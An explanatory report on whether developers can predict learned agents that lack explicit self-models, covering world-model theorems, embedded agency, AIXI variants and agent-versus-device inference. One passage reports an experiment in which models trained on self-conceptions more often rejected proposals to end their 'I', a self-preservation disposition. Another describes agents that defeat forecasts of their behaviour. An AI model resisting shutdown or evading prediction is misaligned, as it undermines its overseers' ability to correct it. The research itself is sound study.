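# Whether learned agents without an explicit self-model can be predicted and described by their developers

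## What a self-model is and what it means to predict an agent

A learned agent is a computer system whose way of acting comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include programs that play video games, robot controllers, and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Some of these systems act competently even though nobody built a representation of themselves into them, and nobody who looked inside has found one. Their developers still have to anticipate what these systems will do and describe them truthfully to the people who rely on them. Whether developers can do this, and whether a representation of self inside the agent would make it easier, depends a good deal on how one defines "self-model" and "predict".

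### Agents and their insides

An agent, in the sense used here, takes in observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with numerical parameters adjusted during training. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines an agent minimally, as a function from histories (everything observed and done so far) to probabilities over actions. It defines an environment as a function from a history and an action to probabilities over the next observation. This definition of an agent does not require the agent to represent itself, and even a lookup table satisfies it.

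Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways of producing a policy. At each step the agent receives the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this scheme and defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will, which includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty cans decides whether to search, wait or go back to recharge based only on whether its battery is high or low. The formalism treats this battery level as a state of the environment, even though the battery is part of the robot's body.

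The designer draws the line between agent and environment to suit the task. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the same problem can have different formulations, depending on how the designer treats a pre-processing step. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether something, such as a thermostat, is an agent at all depends on a choice of reference frame. So anyone who asks whether an agent represents itself must first say what would count as "itself". Developers can predict a system's behavior without settling this, just as a thermostat switches the heating on at the same temperature whether or not it counts as an agent.

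Some agents also contain a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. An agent plans when it forms possible action sequences and evaluates their consequences before acting. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) uses "inner state" for all the intermediate computation behind an action, whether a simulated plan or the activations (momentary numerical outputs) of a network's artificial neurons.

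Developers have two basic tools for making sense of activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from them, such as whether there is a wall ahead. If the probe succeeds on fresh data, the information is there in an easily readable form, but the agent may not use it. To test whether it does, a researcher needs an intervention, which means deliberately changing an inner state and checking whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026), a single-author preprint on very small networks, uses both tools. Ye uses linear probes to look for traces of the network's own activity in its memory. In a separate test, Ye feeds the network's predictor a zero in place of the network's real action, while the real action still affects the world, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

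### Four things called a self-model

A self-model is an agent's internal model of its own body, location, inner states, dispositions or future choices. An explicit self-model is a separate part of the agent, or a variable that someone can read out, while an implicit one shows only in how the agent behaves. Researchers study at least four different things under this heading, and an agent that has one of them may not have the others.

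The most modest kind of self-model is the use of one's own action to predict the next observation. When a person's eyes move, the image slides across the retina, but the room seems to stand still. The usual explanation is an efference copy, an internal copy of the motor command that the brain uses to distinguish sensations it caused from those the world caused. Ye measures the equivalent in a network as "agency gain", which is the prediction error of a model that lacks the action minus the error of an otherwise identical model that has it. A positive gain means that the action carries useful information. An explicit self-model would also have a distinct readable state, something like "I am acting now", but a network can make full use of its own action in prediction without encoding such a state in readable form.

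Another candidate is a variable for the agent's own body or location, such as the angle of a joint or a position on a map. The responses of any robot that avoids bumping into things depend on its location. The location is explicit only if a developer can point to the variable, read "cell 3" from it, overwrite it with "cell 4", and see the robot behave accordingly. Ye sets a similar standard for self-representation in general. The variable must improve prediction, a linear probe must be able to read it, and the system's own dynamics must maintain it without outside supervision. The can-collecting robot's battery reading would fail the last condition, since a sensor supplies it afresh at each step. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) puts body calibration low on a ladder of designs. Systems that track only the task and, in the simplest case, their own needs are below it. Identifiers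 that link one episode to the next are above it, and a narrative model of the agent's own states, capabilities and history is at the top.

A model of one's own policy is more demanding. Every agent has dispositions because it has a policy, but an explicit model of them would be a component that the agent or a developer could consult to find out what the agent would do in a situation without putting the agent in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two characters to illustrate when such a model matters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a screen and a controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts in, so she has to reason about her own choice as a fact about that world.

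An agent that already knows what it will do can have trouble choosing. Suppose that Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. One standard method scores each action by its average payoff in the cases where she takes it, which requires dividing by the probability that she takes it. If she already knows that she will take the ten, the probability of taking the five is zero, and the method fails because it would have to divide by zero. Agents that choose by searching for logical proofs can do worse. Given enough time, one such agent proves that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever follows. These idealised reasoners are very different from trained networks, but they show that an accurate model of its own policy does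 not automatically benefit an agent.

The last is verbal self-description, which in practice concerns language models. It is explicit because anyone can read it, but it has no guaranteed connection to whatever produces the behaviour, and it may not even be clear what it is about. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list five things that a model's "I" could refer to: its parameter file, the running process, the family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. Deleting a stored version of the model would destroy an "I" that refers to the parameter file, but not one that refers to the goal, as long as some system still pursues that goal.

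Hao and Ho then trained five openly available models on each of these self-conceptions, using 1,200 short dialogues per conception that stated what the model is and contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. They then asked the models to approve or reject proposals to end one of the five things. Averaged over the five models, those trained on each conception became 8 to 52 percentage points more likely to reject the proposal that would end whatever they had learned to call "I". Resistance to the other proposals fell more often than it rose. These were answers to written scenarios, so they are weak evidence about what a deployed system would do. But they make it plausible that a sentence a model has learned about itself can help cause its dispositions as well as describe them, which matters for prediction.

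### What there is to predict, and how to describe it

Predicting an agent can mean several things. The narrowest is predicting its next action or next few actions. Chung and colleagues formalize this as estimating the probability of a particular sequence of actions, given the current state and action. Their example is predicting whether a self-driving car will turn left or right in the next minute. They distinguish this from estimating the probability that some condition comes true at least once within a given number of steps, such as the car running a red light within a minute. An observer may be good at one and poor at the other, because many different sequences of actions can lead to the same event.

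Developers often care less about what an agent does at a particular moment than about how it tends to behave across situations. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One system's failures can be predicted from how winding the road is, and another's from how foggy the weather is. Two more are predictable if the observer knows both features, while neither feature helps much with the remaining two. A passenger could therefore make a sensible decision about when to stay at home with only some of the six systems.

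Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is the hardest to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent picks the best action according to its internal world model. They also assume that this model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where the observer watched it. They call the agent weakly predictable in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. An agent may not be even weakly predictable. In their medical example, two world models fit everything the observer has seen an AI doctor do, but they lead to opposite treatments once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure.

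How predictable an agent is depends on who is predicting it and with what resources. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor from a given family can reach with a given amount of data and computation. The predictor may be a person, a separately trained model, or the system itself.

Developers can describe an agent by its behaviour, its beliefs and goals, or its mechanism. A behavioural description states what the agent does under which conditions. Describing the agent by its beliefs and goals means taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", which is to treat the system as having beliefs and goals and expect it to act sensibly on them. A mechanistic description sets out the computation that leads from observation to action. A description can be useful for prediction without being true of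 the mechanism, and developers may not see the difference until conditions change.

### An agent in a corridor

A toy example illustrates these distinctions. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. Its one sensor detects whether there is a wall immediately to its right, and its policy is to move right unless there is one, and otherwise stay put. It has no variable for its position, no model of its policy and no way to describe itself, yet a developer can predict its behavior completely. From cell 2 it will move right three times and then stop. After *t* steps from cell *s*, its position is the smaller of *s* + *t* and 5. The same method works for a corridor of 500 cells.

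A description of an agent can fit every observation and still be wrong. Suppose the treat was always in cell 5 while the developer was watching. The descriptions "it wants the treat", "it goes right until it meets a wall" and "the sensor's no-wall signal drives the motor" fit the observations equally well. If the developer then moves the treat to cell 1 and puts the agent in cell 3, the goal-based description wrongly predicts that the agent will go left. The error is in the developer's description. A self-model inside the agent might have helped the developer avoid it, but looking at the wiring would have helped too.

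A second agent instead goes left or right at each step according to a fair coin, and it carries an explicit, accurate model of its own policy, "I choose left or right at random". This model leaves out nothing about the policy, yet nobody can expect to guess the next action correctly more than half the time, and a forecast of the next five actions has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knows the exact bias still has an average squared error of 0.21, where perfect foresight would score zero. For the fair coin, the error is 0.25.

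Some of the coin-flipper's behaviour is still predictable. If it starts in cell 3, the chance that it reaches one end of the corridor within two steps is one half, and within twenty steps it is 99.9 per cent. Its long-run share of left moves is also easy to forecast. If the "coin" is a pseudo-random number generator, a developer who has the program and its starting value can compute every move in advance. That developer would be relying on the mechanism and could ignore the agent's true statement about itself.

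The third version uses the first agent again, but with a door between cells 3 and 4. The door is open on each step with a probability of 30 per cent, and when it is shut, the sensor reports a wall. The policy is unchanged and the developer knows all of it, but can now say only that an agent in cell 3 has a 30 per cent chance of moving on the next step and an 83 per cent chance of getting through within five steps. Chung and colleagues state the general principle that even with access to the policy, nobody can compute future actions directly, because the future states are unknown. They add that with a perfect model of the environment, one could compute the exact distribution of what the agent will do. Here the developer lacks knowledge about the door, so giving the agent a variable for "I am in cell 3", or a model of its own rule, would tell the developer nothing new. The description "it moves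 right unless it senses a wall" remains true, so a developer can describe an agent fully and still be unable to say what it will do next.

A self-model is therefore neither logically necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be predictable. But the corridor agents have policies that can be stated in a sentence, whereas a trained network may have billions of parameters, and its developers cannot work out its policy by reading them. If such a network had a compact, accurate model of its own dispositions, and someone could read it, predicting the network's behavior might take much less work.

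Whether a self-model helps developers predict an agent in practice, and if so for which agents and prediction tasks, is an open empirical question. It can be tested with a comparison much like the one behind agency gain, which measures how much an agent's predictions of the world improve when the agent has access to its own action. The developer's version would measure how much predictions of the agent improve when the predictor has access to the agent's self-model, compared with an equally well-resourced predictor that has only the behaviour or only the rest of the inner state. An agent that shows one of these gains may not show the other.

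## What theorems say an agent must represent

Nobody has proved that every competent agent must contain a self-model. Such a proof would let developers assume that a competent agent has one without checking. Researchers have proved several results of the same form about models of the world, and these also bear on self-models, partly because of what they leave out.

The best-known attempt to prove what an agent must represent dates from 1970, when the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within bounds, as a thermostat does with temperature. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain that "model" here meant something like a coarse-grained copy, whose states correspond to those of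 the regulated system and change in step with them. Conant and Ashby concluded that there was no point in designing a regulator except by building a model first.

Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than their title claims. Virgo and colleagues point out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that even under several strong assumptions, the proof shows only that a regulator that makes its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as the model, but it may assign the same action to every state, in which case it contains no information about the environment.

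The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, the world is its own best model, and all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations of the surroundings. The corridor agent of the previous section, which moves right until it senses a wall, is a very simple example. Researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate lifelike systems, have produced many better ones.

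### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues defend a version of the 1970 claim by changing what it means to have a model. Their agent and environment are two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings at each step. An observer decides what counts as success, for instance a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. The agent regulates well if there is a set of joint states (a state of the agent paired with a state of the environment) that all count as success, and the two machines never leave this set once they are in it. For each state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states paired with it in this set and call the list the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, in that the new list after each action and reading includes every environment state that is still possible given the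 old list, the action and the reading.

If the corridor agent has one bit that stores its latest sensor reading, and success means standing in cell 5, then the agent stays in cell 5 once it is there with the bit set to "wall". This one joint state is enough to let the observer say that the agent believes it is in cell 5 whenever the bit is set to "wall". That is a belief about the agent's own location, since the environment's state can include the agent's position. But the agent still has only one bit, and in a corridor of 500 cells the observer would interpret the same bit as a belief about cell 500.

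The theorem applies even to a doorstop. It has one state and no sensors, and it succeeds by existing, so its "belief" is an unchanging list of acceptable states of the world. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. Most agents fall between the two. Virgo and colleagues conclude that creatures like Brooks's do have models in the new sense, but that these models may contain very little. The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that holds its body temperature steady, but even then the model it yields is of the environment.

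This is a formal version of the intentional stance, in which the beliefs attributed to an agent depend on the observer's choices. The observer draws the agent's boundary, decides what the agent is trying to do and picks the set of joint states. Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are still real properties of the system. But to build the interpretation, a developer must already know how the agent and its environment behave together, and anyone who knows that can predict the agent without mentioning beliefs.

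### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about what an agent must have learned about its true environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that its rules do not change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with some probability *P*. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with a bounded error.

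The agent's policy receives a goal along with the history and returns an action, which makes it "goal-conditioned". A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine such sub-goals in a fixed order, and may offer alternatives. One example in the paper is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures competence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, if the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

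A developer can recover *P* by offering the agent a choice and observing which option it pursues. In the earlier corridor example, the door between cells 3 and 4 opens on 30 per cent of steps. Suppose a more capable robot is there, one that can also move left and accepts goals. A developer who does not know how often the door opens gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can try the door ten times and get through at most *r* times, or try it ten times and get through more than *r* times. The two options require different first moves, so the first move shows which one the robot is pursuing.

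With *r* = 2, the "at most" half has a 38 per cent chance of coming true, so a perfect robot chooses "more than". With *r* = 3, the chance is 65 per cent, and the robot switches to "at most". The switch marks the median number of successes, so the developer estimates *P* as 3/10. With ten trials this estimate is coarse, because any probability from about 0.26 to 0.35 would put the switch in the same place, but more trials would narrow that range. An imperfect robot may also choose the worse half when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less certain, but a low failure rate limits this uncertainty.

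For a deterministic agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. At *n* = 51 the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45, and the bound is about 0.105. At *n* = 201 the denominator is 180 and the bound is about 0.053, so making the goals about four times as deep halves the error bound. The bound becomes small even for a poor agent if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, it is 0.158 at *n* = 201 and 0.053 at *n* = 1,801.

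For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. When *P* = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 201, it is about 0.0105. The agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned whether the event happens once in a hundred tries or almost never. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn such transitions, which may be the ones that matter to a developer worried about accidents.

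The procedure only requires giving the policy goals and observing what it does, without access to the agent's activations. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*. This result is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

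Brooks's position still holds for agents with one fixed job, such as a thermostat or a corridor agent, because the theorem does not cover them. An agent that can pursue many long goals in the same environment must learn how that environment works. But "contains a world model" here means that the agent's policy determines one. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists but do not show that the agent uses it to plan. (Researchers have found planning in some networks that nobody gave a world model, but they found it by looking inside the networks.) The procedure also does not recover the agent's own picture of the world, which may be mistaken. If we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to some internal model, the same procedure returns that model. This second version would be more useful to a developer who wants to anticipate an agent's mistakes, but it assumes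 that the agent has an internal model.

### Short horizons, random choices and hidden states

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, where an agent cares only about the state immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so no procedure can recover them from its policy. In the corridor, a robot in cell 3 that wants to be in cell 4 at the next step should move right whether the door opens 30 per cent of the time or 3 per cent, and it has to distinguish the two only when it has longer goals.

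Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random. The developer now looks for the threshold at which the agent's more probable choice changes. The failure rate must stay below one half, because an agent can always achieve at least half the best possible success by tossing a coin between the two halves of each goal, and its choices then carry no information. The guarantee is also weaker, with an error bound of about 0.079 for *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, against 0.053 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough to extract the model, a much weaker requirement than competence at every goal of a given depth.

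Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent sees the full state. Oddly, even an agent whose observations are all identical must then "contain" the world model, because the goals refer to hidden states. The agent has to pick the more likely half at the first step. It can then act at random, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

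*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this by defining goals in terms of what the agent can observe, and it assumes only that the agent has low regret on average. Regret is the share of achievable success that the agent misses. Each test prescribes a sequence of actions and has the agent bet on whether certain observations will follow. An agent with low average regret must rarely choose the worse side of a bet unless the two sides are almost equally good. Bets at even odds reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half, so a developer who wants to estimate the probability itself has to repeat the bet at different odds.

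Nayebi's result on memory matters more here. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. An agent whose memory does not distinguish these histories must get at least one of the bets wrong, so an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes them. Nayebi calls results of this kind selection theorems, because the tasks select the internal structure. But he also states that no theorem can require an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

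### What follows for self-models

The model that a developer extracts from a policy gives the probability of each next state for a given action, but not which action the agent will take. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal. The procedure therefore needs the policy as an input, but the policy is what someone forecasting the agent's behavior would want to know.

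A developer can often work out a perfect agent's choices from its world model and goal, but a merely competent agent may have more than one acceptable choice. Suppose a robot will try the door 100 times, and its goal is to get through either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The chances of these outcomes are about 55 and 45 per cent. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 may aim for either, since 45 is more than four-fifths of 55. A developer who knows the world, the goal and the failure rate still cannot tell which it will choose.

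The extracted model covers the agent's body exactly as far as the state does. If the state includes a battery level, a competent agent must have learned how its actions drain the battery, but nothing follows about what it has learned about its body when the state lists only the positions of objects in a room.

Nayebi's memory result can be extended a little to cover an agent's own state. A robot with no battery gauge might have a 90 per cent chance of getting back to its charger after a short trip and a 10 per cent chance after a long one, while its sensors show the same scene in both cases. If its memory does not distinguish the two cases, it must bet the same way in both, and on average it misses 44 per cent of the success it could have had. A robot that does well on such bets must therefore have memory that tracks its own battery. This is a modest self-model that the tasks make necessary,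 but it may be implicit, since the theorem does not require a variable that anyone can easily read.

These theorems do not show that an agent must model its own policy. Nayebi's tests specify the actions and require the agent to predict what will follow, and the probabilities that Richens and colleagues extract are also conditional on a given action. None of these tests rewards the agent for knowing what it would choose if left to itself, so by Nayebi's own principle, none of them can require it to represent those choices. Capable agents may still have such a model, but these proofs give no reason to expect one.

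A developer who has the policy and a good world model can predict the agent's behaviour without finding a self-model. The developer feeds the current state to the policy to get an action, uses the world model to draw the next state, and repeats. The weak point is the world model, whose small errors can compound over many steps. For example, a plan might need twenty steps in a row to succeed, each with a true probability of 0.95. For goals of depth 43 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound of Richens and colleagues permits an estimate of 0.90 for each step. The developer would then estimate the plan's chance of success at 12 per cent, when the true chance is 36 per cent.

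Description is limited here too. Nayebi shows that even a perfect table of transition probabilities does not generally settle what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If a robot grips a cup hard and breaks it, the developer can learn from the table how often a gentle grip breaks cups, but not whether this cup would have survived one.

### The case from embedded agency

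The results of Richens, Cifuentes and Nayebi all keep the agent's decision-making separate from the environment it must learn about. Researchers who study embedded agency argue that this separation hides a need for self-knowledge. Their standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, updates the weights as it observes, and plans by exhaustive search for the most reward. It is the formal counterpart of Alexei, the player outside the video game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it treats its policy as fixed whatever happens in the environment.

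Some failures follow from this picture. AIXI has no hypothesis in which an event in the world rewrites its own decision rule, so it cannot weigh the risk of damage to the computer that runs it. It is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI. Nor can it take into account that other agents may resemble it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this last failure with two identical copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Copies that regard their own choice as separate from the rest of the world both defect, while copies that regard it as evidence of what the other will do both cooperate and end up better off.

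Wyeth and Hutter analyse "joint AIXI", which makes the obvious repair of letting the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They prove that its beliefs can go wrong in a very simple environment, where each observation just repeats the agent's last action. AIXI easily predicts these observations, but joint AIXI assigns them a probability that shrinks towards zero for some sequences of actions. This happens because joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is right, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it is bad at predicting what they lead to.

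Wyeth and Hutter present this as a worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, and a technical adjustment to its probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments. Still, this is a second example, after the five- and ten-dollar bills, of self-knowledge making an idealised agent worse.

More elaborate designs do better. Reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. It does this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that may consult the same device. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, which comes closest to a self-model in the sense of this report. Self-AIXI holds weighted hypotheses about its own policy as well as the usual ones about the environment. At each step it estimates how much reward each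 action would bring if it went on behaving as it predicts it will, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It adds that action to the record from which it predicts itself. Because its self-prediction gradually absorbs each small improvement, Self-AIXI never searches through long plans.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. The proof requires a condition on how the agent's shortfall behaves after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the self-predicting agent's approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

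Nearly all of these arguments are about the agent's competence, such as whether it earns more reward, learns the right probabilities or cooperates with its copies, rather than how well an outsider can forecast it. Self-AIXI illustrates how different these questions are. Its predictions of its own actions become accurate over time if its true policy is among its hypotheses. But they depend only on its starting weights and the record of its actions, observations and rewards, so an outsider with the same information would arrive at the same predictions. Reading them from the agent would save the outsider an enormous amount of computation, which could be very useful in a real system, but would add nothing to what the agent's behaviour had already revealed about it.

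Meulemans and colleagues come nearest to a claim about prediction by others. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and use what they know of their own behaviour to forecast agents that work in similar ways. When such similarities exist, this makes their forecasts more accurate on average. The benefit goes to forecasters that resemble the agent they are predicting, which human developers mostly do not. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, two agents with the same goal and the same world model may act differently because one treats its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do and the other does not. To predict an agent, a developer may therefore need to know whether it has a self-model and how it reasons with it.

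One remedy for the trouble with self-knowledge makes the agent harder to predict. *Embedded Agency* discusses agents that take every available action with at least some small probability, so that they learn each action's consequences from experience and do not have to reason about actions they know they will never take. If such an agent has two options and takes each at least 1 per cent of the time, nobody can expect to predict its next choice correctly more than 99 per cent of the time without predicting its source of randomness.

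### An agent that reads the forecast

Some limits on prediction hold whether or not an agent has a self-model. Suppose an agent in the middle of the corridor reads a forecast of its next move, then goes right if the forecast is "left" and left if it is "right". No forecast that it reads can be correct. The agent doesn't need a self-model to do this, only a way of reading the forecast. Its developer understands it completely and can predict its move perfectly, as long as the agent doesn't read the prediction.

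Announcing a probability instead of a flat forecast does not help the developer much. Suppose the developer announces a probability *p* that the agent will go left, and the agent goes left if *p* is below one half and right otherwise. The squared error is then *p*² when *p* is at least one half, and (1 − *p*)² when it is less. The developer does best by announcing exactly one half, for an error of 0.25. This is also the best score possible for the agent that tosses a fair coin, although the agent here is deterministic.

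The difficulty comes from the agent's abrupt reversal at one half. If an agent's response varies smoothly with the announced probability, at least one forecast remains correct after it is announced. For example, suppose an agent goes left with a probability of 0.9 minus half the announced figure. If the developer announces 0.6, the agent goes left with a probability of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the forecast is right.

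Giving an agent an explicit self-model does not solve this problem, and can create it inside the agent. If an agent consults a component that predicts its next move and then does the opposite, the component will always be wrong, however well it was built. Keeping the developer's forecast secret does not always help either, because an agent that can run the forecasting program can produce the forecast itself. If the program works by simulating the agent, it must simulate the agent running the program, and so on without end. The developer can still truthfully say that the agent will do the opposite of whatever the agent expects the forecast to be.

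## Predicting an agent from its behaviour alone

The procedure that recovers a world model from a policy works only if the developer can give the agent goals and watch what it chooses. Often a developer has only a record of what the agent observed and did. People predict animals and each other from the same kind of evidence, by guessing at their beliefs and goals. Much of the research on predicting artificial agents is an attempt to make this guessing precise.

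### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting a system. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. This works in principle for any system, but predicting a chess computer this way would take far too much work. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what its makers built it to do, and so expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what a rational agent would believe and want in the system's situation, and predicts its behaviour from that. For example, a chess player who leaves a queen undefended expects the computer to take it.

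The design stance is less reliable for learned agents than for clocks, because developers design the training process, not the policy it produces. Developers who predict that an agent will do what they trained it to do are guessing how training turned out.

The intentional stance doesn't require the system to represent itself. The predictor attributes beliefs and goals to the system, as the observer does in the regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues, and judges them by whether the predictions come true. Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* that an agent may be unaware of the rationale for its own behaviour, for instance when it learned the behaviour rather than planning it.

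How much the intentional stance helps depends on the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

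### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and describe a system either as a device or as an agent. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a function that the system optimises, such as a reward for reaching a red balloon, and derives the moves from it, with some allowance for mistakes. If the observer initially considers the two descriptions equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

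P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Suppose a robot moves through a maze in which any of 16 cells could be its goal, and an observer sees eight moves, each of which takes it closer to one particular cell. A crude device description gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4, so the eight moves have a probability of (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. An agent description includes a goal, and the right cell has a prior probability of 1/16. If each move towards that cell has a probability of 0.8, the total is 1/16 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0105. The ratio is about 690 to 1 in favour of the agent description. (The other 15 cells would add a little more, since some of them predict some of the same moves.) The odds for the agent description start at 1 to 16 and each move multiplies them by 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, so they first favour it on the third move.

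This comparison is unfair to devices, because the crude description amounts to pure chance. In Orseau and colleagues' model, a device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. The model starts with no preference among the actions in each context and learns their frequencies as it goes. If all eight moves in the example were steps to the right in the same context, along an open passage, this model would give them a probability of 1 in 165. The agent description's advantage would shrink from 690:1 to less than 2:1. To show that it has a goal, the robot has to make turns that its immediate surroundings do not explain.

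Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. It classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, with odds of more than 200 million to one, and one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to one. Another system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the method still classified it as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach. It classified a system that followed walls as a device, although someone might say that the system wanted to avoid them.

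Whether an observer classifies a system as an agent or a device can depend on what the observer assumes about agents. One system headed for a balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. The observer classified it as an agent if the observer's model allowed agents to change goals occasionally, and as a device if the model did not.

Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on which goals the observer considers. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that for every deterministic policy there is some combination of goal and environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. Usually there are many such combinations. With no restriction on goals, the wall-follower is a perfectly rational agent too. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle. Orseau and colleagues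 get a clear answer because they consider only four goals, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning takes it for granted that the system has a goal, and looks for a reward that would make its behaviour a sensible choice. Classical methods assume that the behaviour is optimal. Maximum-entropy methods assume only that better actions are more probable. In the simplest case, with a single decision,

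P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the action)

When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

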